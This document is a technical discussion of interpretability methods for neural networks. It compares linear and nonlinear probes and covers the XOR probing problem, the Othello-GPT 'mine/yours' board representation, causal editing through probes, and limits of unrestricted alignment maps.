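For familiar, broad concepts in language models, the best estimate of what linear probes miss is still the 0.17-point advantage of sparse coding on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. This is far smaller than the ozone gap, but neither language model passed its activations through a narrow layer.

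In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) narrowed Pythia's activations by keeping only the top PCA directions before fitting a linear probe. The model still ran on the full activations, so this tests the effect of narrowing the probe's input, not of a bottleneck inside the network. In judging whether film reviews were positive, the probe was more accurate with a narrower input when it had 2,000 labelled examples and the model had trained for a long time. With many more examples, keeping all the directions was best. With only about 100, the best width was large again, perhaps because sentiment does not lie mainly along the top directions.

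Because PCA is an affine map, the improvement must come from the limited number of labels. Njaradi and colleagues work out when this happens for linear regression on data with one dominant direction. Let $p$ be the width, $n$ the number of labelled examples (more than $p$), $S$ the ratio of signal to noise, and $a$ the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the dominant direction. If the unlabelled data is unlimited, dropping the weakest directions raises the error only when

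$$\frac{p}{n} < \frac{S(1 - a^2)}{1 + S(1 - a^2)}$$

For a layer 512 wide with $S = 4$ and $a^2 = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 2/3, so narrowing stops helping at about 770 examples. If the concept lies mostly along the dominant direction, with $a^2 = 0.95$, the threshold rises to about 3,070. With fewer examples than the threshold, a linear probe can score higher on a narrower code even though the code contains less information, which would hide part of a real loss.

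## Whether a nonlinear probe found the concept or computed it

A large probe gap shows that a concept is present in the code and that a linear probe can't read it. It doesn't show that the network stores the concept in a nonlinear format, because a strong enough probe can succeed by computing the concept from other features in the code.

### Two stored bits and their XOR

Suppose a code holds two independent features, $a$ and $b$, each +1 or -1, on separate axes, and the label says whether they match. This is an XOR code, so a logistic probe is at chance. An MLP with two hidden units is right every time, because

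$$ab = \text{ReLU}(a+b) + \text{ReLU}(-a-b) - 1$$

The probe gap is as large as it can be, yet the network may never use $ab$. With 20 such features, there are 190 pairs to match and $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ possible yes-no labels. A big enough MLP with enough data could learn any of these labels, but nobody would say that the network represents them all.

The usual controls don't catch a probe that computes $ab$ itself. The rule for $ab$ is simple and holds on new examples, so the probe passes held-out tests, shuffled-label tests and control tasks, which all test for memorization. A comparison with an untrained network doesn't help either if training put $a$ and $b$ on their axes.

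The objection that a nonlinear probe may have computed the concept rather than found it in the code matters only for claims about what the network represents or uses. If a probe can compute the concept from the code, the bottleneck preserved the information needed to do so.

Linear probes are not immune. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$ because the network needs to know when both features are on. Then

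$$ab = 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b) - a - b - 1$$

so a linear probe on that unit, $a$ and $b$ now reads the match perfectly, as a by-product. Shi and colleagues point out that even randomly initialized networks make many functions of their input linearly readable. A linear probe can compute less than an MLP, but it can still find things the network has no use for.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known example of this problem comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own. The trapped discs then change color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was the list of moves so far, without the board, and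 its task was to predict a legal next move. Its top choice was illegal in 0.01% of cases. This rose to only 0.02% when they removed a quarter of the game tree from training by leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the error rate at each probe's best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
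|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| MLP | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The MLP probably didn't compute the board from the raw moves, because it failed to do so on the untrained network. But it could still have computed the board from simpler features that exist only in the trained network.

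The nonlinear probe of Othello-GPT probably computed the color of each disc from other information in the network. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed a neuron that seemed to fire on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colors were reversed. Nanda therefore trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were nearly opposite. The network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

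Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and -1 for "yours", and let $t$ be +1 if Black is to move and -1 if White is. A disc is black when $mt = 1$, so color is the XOR code from above. Across all moves, black discs are "mine" about half the time, so the class means nearly coincide and a linear probe can't separate black from white. It can still identify empty squares. About half of all squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned disc colors at random would score about 75%.

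*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports almost exactly that. The table gives accuracy in percent, with layers numbered as in the paper.

| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| MLP: black, white, empty | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

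The last row is probably shifted by one layer. It starts at 90.9% for layer 0, which the paper defines as the activations before any processing. But the paper also reports that its probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones there only 76.8% of the time, and a probe can't identify a square's full state more often than it can tell whether the square is empty. With the shift corrected, the row would read 90.9, 97.2 and 99.4, still ahead of the MLP at every layer. The paper's untrained baseline also looks wrong. Its accuracy is 34% to 37%, which is worse than answering "empty" every time, whereas by Li and colleagues' figures a linear probe on an untrained network scores above 70%.

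Neither oddity undermines the main result, which others have repeated. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported accuracies from 90.8% to 99.5% with the new labels, and its linear probe worked even on a one-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the board. Their finding supports the claim that the board is present, but not any claim about its format.

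### Trying other labels

A tester should try other ways of labeling the same facts before calling a code nonlinear. Nanda's method of splitting the data by player generalizes to other properties. The tester chooses a second property, fits a separate linear probe for the concept at each of its values, and compares the probes' directions. If they are nearly opposite, the second property flips the sign of the code, and a label that accounts for the flip will be linearly decodable across the whole dataset. This takes almost no compute, but the tester has to think of the second property.

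Relabeling can explain only so much, because what counts as linear depends on the labels. If a layer holds the four-point code $x$ and a separate copy of food, $s$, then $x - 2s$ is the XOR of food and country. The code is nonlinear for "country" but linear for this odd combination. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron holding the square of the distance between two objects. That neuron could be described as a nonlinear code for distance or as a linear code for the quantity in Newton's law.

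Linearity alone doesn't show which labels are right. For Othello, other evidence supports "mine" and "yours". The rules are the same for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs are "mine" and which are "yours", and some of the network's attention heads attend only to the player's own previous moves or only to the opponent's. In the puzzle network, the evidence for "country" is that the network has to output it.

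Some codes stay nonlinear under any simple relabeling. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The networks stored each token as a vector whose direction depended on the token's identity and whose size depended on its position. The paper compares the resulting layers of different magnitudes to an onion. Suppose the tokens A and B have directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the scale is 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second. The first coordinate is then 1.1 for AA, 1 for AB, 0.1 for BA and 0 for BB. Sequences that end in A alternate with those that end in B along this coordinate, so no threshold on it separates them, and the AUC is 0.75.

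Width seems to matter. Networks with 48 or 64 units learned only the onion solution, while those with 128 or more gave each position its own linear subspace. This is some of the better evidence that a tight layer can push ordinary training towards a nonlinear code, but it comes from toy networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a variable stored in a nonlinear form.

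### Restricting the reader

One reply to the objection is to run the activations through the network's own later layers, keeping those layers frozen, and fit a linear probe to their output. The later layers' weights weren't fitted to the tester's labels, so if the probe succeeds, the network did the nonlinear computation. This is a good reason to prefer a frozen decoder to a new MLP, but it isn't a complete answer, because the later layers may make the concept readable by accident, as the unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$ does.

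Another reply is to limit what the probe can compute. With 20 stored bits, a quadratic probe can compute the 190 pairwise XORs but none of the 1,140 three-way ones. A probe confined to two directions can use only two of the 20 axes at full strength. Success with a restricted probe therefore rules out many ways the probe could have computed the concept, but not the simplest, since $ab$ needs only degree two and two directions.

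A more direct check is to give the nonlinear probe the linear readings of other known features instead of the code itself. If it still does as well, its success is no reason to think that the code stores the concept separately. If it does much worse, either the code holds the concept in some other way or the tester's list of features is incomplete. For example, before Nanda's post, a list for Othello would probably not have included "mine".

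### Editing what the probe reads

Geiger and colleagues give three conditions for part of a system to represent a property: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. A simple extra test, based on the third, uses inputs that the network gets wrong. If the network answers "no country" for a text that names one, and the code for that text is where the codes for texts without a country usually are, the error in the code explains the network's wrong answer.

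To test use, researchers edit the code and watch the output. A linear probe supplies one vector to add. A nonlinear probe needs a procedure, and Li and colleagues' gradient method is the usual starting point. For a bottleneck it could go like this:

1. Choose an input and a new value for the concept. Write down which outputs should change and which shouldn't.
2. Run the network as far as the code. Keep the weights of the network and the probe fixed from here on.
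3. Compute the probe's loss for the new value and the gradient of that loss with respect to the code. Move the code a small step against the gradient.
4. Repeat until the probe's score is typical of real examples with the new value, then stop.
5. Check with other probes that the other concepts have kept their values.
6. Run the rest of the network from the edited code and compare the outputs with the list from step 1.

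In the four-point code, suppose a probe scores country as $2 - |x|$. A food sentence with no country has $x = 3$ and a score of -1. Lowering $x$ raises the score, and four steps of 0.5 bring $x$ to 1, where the score is 1. Real food sentences with a country have this same $x$, so the decoder now returns "food" and "country". From $x = -3$, the same procedure raises $x$ to -1. No single vector can make both changes, since adding -2 moves 3 to 1 but moves -3 to -5, which no sentence produces.

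The stopping rule in step 4 matters because the probe's score keeps rising until $x = 0$, where the decoder returns meaningless values of 1.5 for country and 0 for food. Copying the relevant coordinates from a real example that has the new value avoids this problem, as long as the example matches the original in other respects.

In a network with skip connections, one edit may not be enough, because later layers can restore the old value from elsewhere. Li and colleagues therefore edited the last move's activations after layer 4 and again after every later layer. They tried to change the state of one square in each of 1,000 positions, then counted the wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves among the network's top predictions. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edits and 2.68 without them. On 1,000 boards that legal play can't reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

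This was strong evidence that the network uses the activations the MLP probe reads, but not that it uses "black" and "white". With the player to move held fixed, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours", so the edit worked even though the probe had the wrong labels. Nanda and colleagues later did as well by adding one vector per layer for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Their edits averaged 0.10 errors when flipping a disc and 0.02 when erasing one, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

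### What makes a control edit valid

Editing a concept can also change the output of a network that doesn't use that concept. In the two-bit code, any edit that changes $ab$ must change $a$ or $b$. If the network's output is simply $a$, some of those edits will change the output, and the tester may attribute the effect to $ab$. The tester can avoid this mistake by comparing edits that change the same ingredients but affect the concept differently.

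| Edit | Does $ab$ change? | Output if the network uses only $a$ | Output if the network uses $ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip $a$ | Yes | Changes | Changes |
| Flip $b$ | Yes | Stays | Changes |
| Flip both | No | Changes | Stays |

A tester can't distinguish the two networks using only the edit in the first row. In Othello, a comparable test would change the network's record of whose turn it is, if it has one, while leaving "mine" and "yours" unchanged. If the network predicts legal moves directly from "mine" and "yours", its predictions should hardly change.

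When the ingredients are unknown, a control edit should at least match the real one in layer, method and distance moved, and should end where real activations lie. The control could run the same gradient procedure through a probe trained on shuffled labels, or move the code to a different real example with the same value of the concept. The puzzle solver who moved texts around a center did something similar by checking the other seven predictions. Both Othello papers use the unedited network as their baseline. This is a weak control because it only shows how many errors there were to fix, but the weakness is minor in these papers, since random damage is very unlikely to produce the correct set of legal moves for a different board.

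*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores edits by completeness (how fully they change the target concept) and selectivity (how little else they change). Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different quantity. All the leading methods it tested showed a tradeoff between the two scores. Edits that switched a concept to another value were more complete and more reliable than edits that removed it, so switching is a better first test. Nonlinear edits were more reliable than linear ones in early and middle layers but not in later ones. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the risk of the stronger edits as collateral damage. If an edit disturbs many features at once, nobody can tell which of them changed the output.

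### When the map is unrestricted

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if a probe is complex enough, interventions can fail to settle whether it found a concept or computed it. The paper is about causal abstraction, in which researchers test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The test uses a reversible function, the alignment map, to turn a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables. The researcher copies those coordinates from one input's activations into another's, maps the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

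Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs have the same activations at any layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
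- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input. An unrestricted map can use them to look up the input, run the algorithm itself, and write the variable into the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the reverse map can output activations that make the network give the required answer. A bottleneck that gave two inputs exactly the same code would violate the second assumption, but in practice a bottleneck can lose a great deal of information without doing so.

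The experiments suggest that ordinary training can find such maps. In one task, the network had to answer "yes" if the vectors were equal in both of two pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. A flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. For Pythia language models with random weights, the map reached 100% accuracy. It also did well on the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. On the 410-million-parameter model, a deep nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, while the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly as the model learned.

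On the first task, no map got much above 50% for an algorithm that starts by copying the first vector, probably because the maps were too small. On the second, the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the training sentences. The perfect scores therefore depended on familiar names. Holding out names, as recommended earlier for country probes, reveals this dependence.

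An intervention through a flexible map has the same weakness as a flexible probe, because the map can do the computation itself and then set the network's activations to values that produce the right answer. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is reason to expect a linear code, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Geiger and colleagues think the most useful guide to which maps to allow is how well the resulting explanation generalizes and predicts. In practice, a nonlinear map should at least work on new kinds of input and fail on an untrained network.

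Edits through a probe are less exposed to this problem than the maps are. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network's outputs correct, whereas Li and colleagues trained their probe only on board labels and used the outputs to choose where to start editing. The low error count therefore confirmed a real prediction, even if the labels were not the ones the network itself used.

### Six levels of claim

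Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels, which help distinguish these results. The last column lists the tests discussed here by level.

| Level | Claim | Test that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores the activations | Any successful probe, on the code or on a reconstruction computed only from it |
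| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind reads the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe for linear decoders, an MLP probe for MLPs of that size |
| 3. Identification | A method has recovered the feature's own direction from the activations | Recovery of known directions in simulated data |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations | Running the later layers on the reconstruction |
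| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behavior by the claimed route | Edits, with valid control edits |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to | New edits whose results the explanation predicts in advance |

This report calls level 1 "present" and level 2 with a linear decoder "linearly accessible". A nonlinear probe's success supports only the first two levels, however high its score. A reconstruction can support level 4 for the whole layer, but not for any one concept, as when Bond and colleagues fed reconstructed features back into a vision model.

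The levels are kinds of evidence, and a higher one doesn't guarantee those below it. Li and colleagues' edits supported level 5 for the activations they changed, even though no one had yet identified the directions for "mine" and "yours". Level 6 is still unresolved even for Othello-GPT. In the second half of a game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where a probe can read the whole board correctly, so it probably has other ways of finding them. Edits to the board representation still worked in that half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit.
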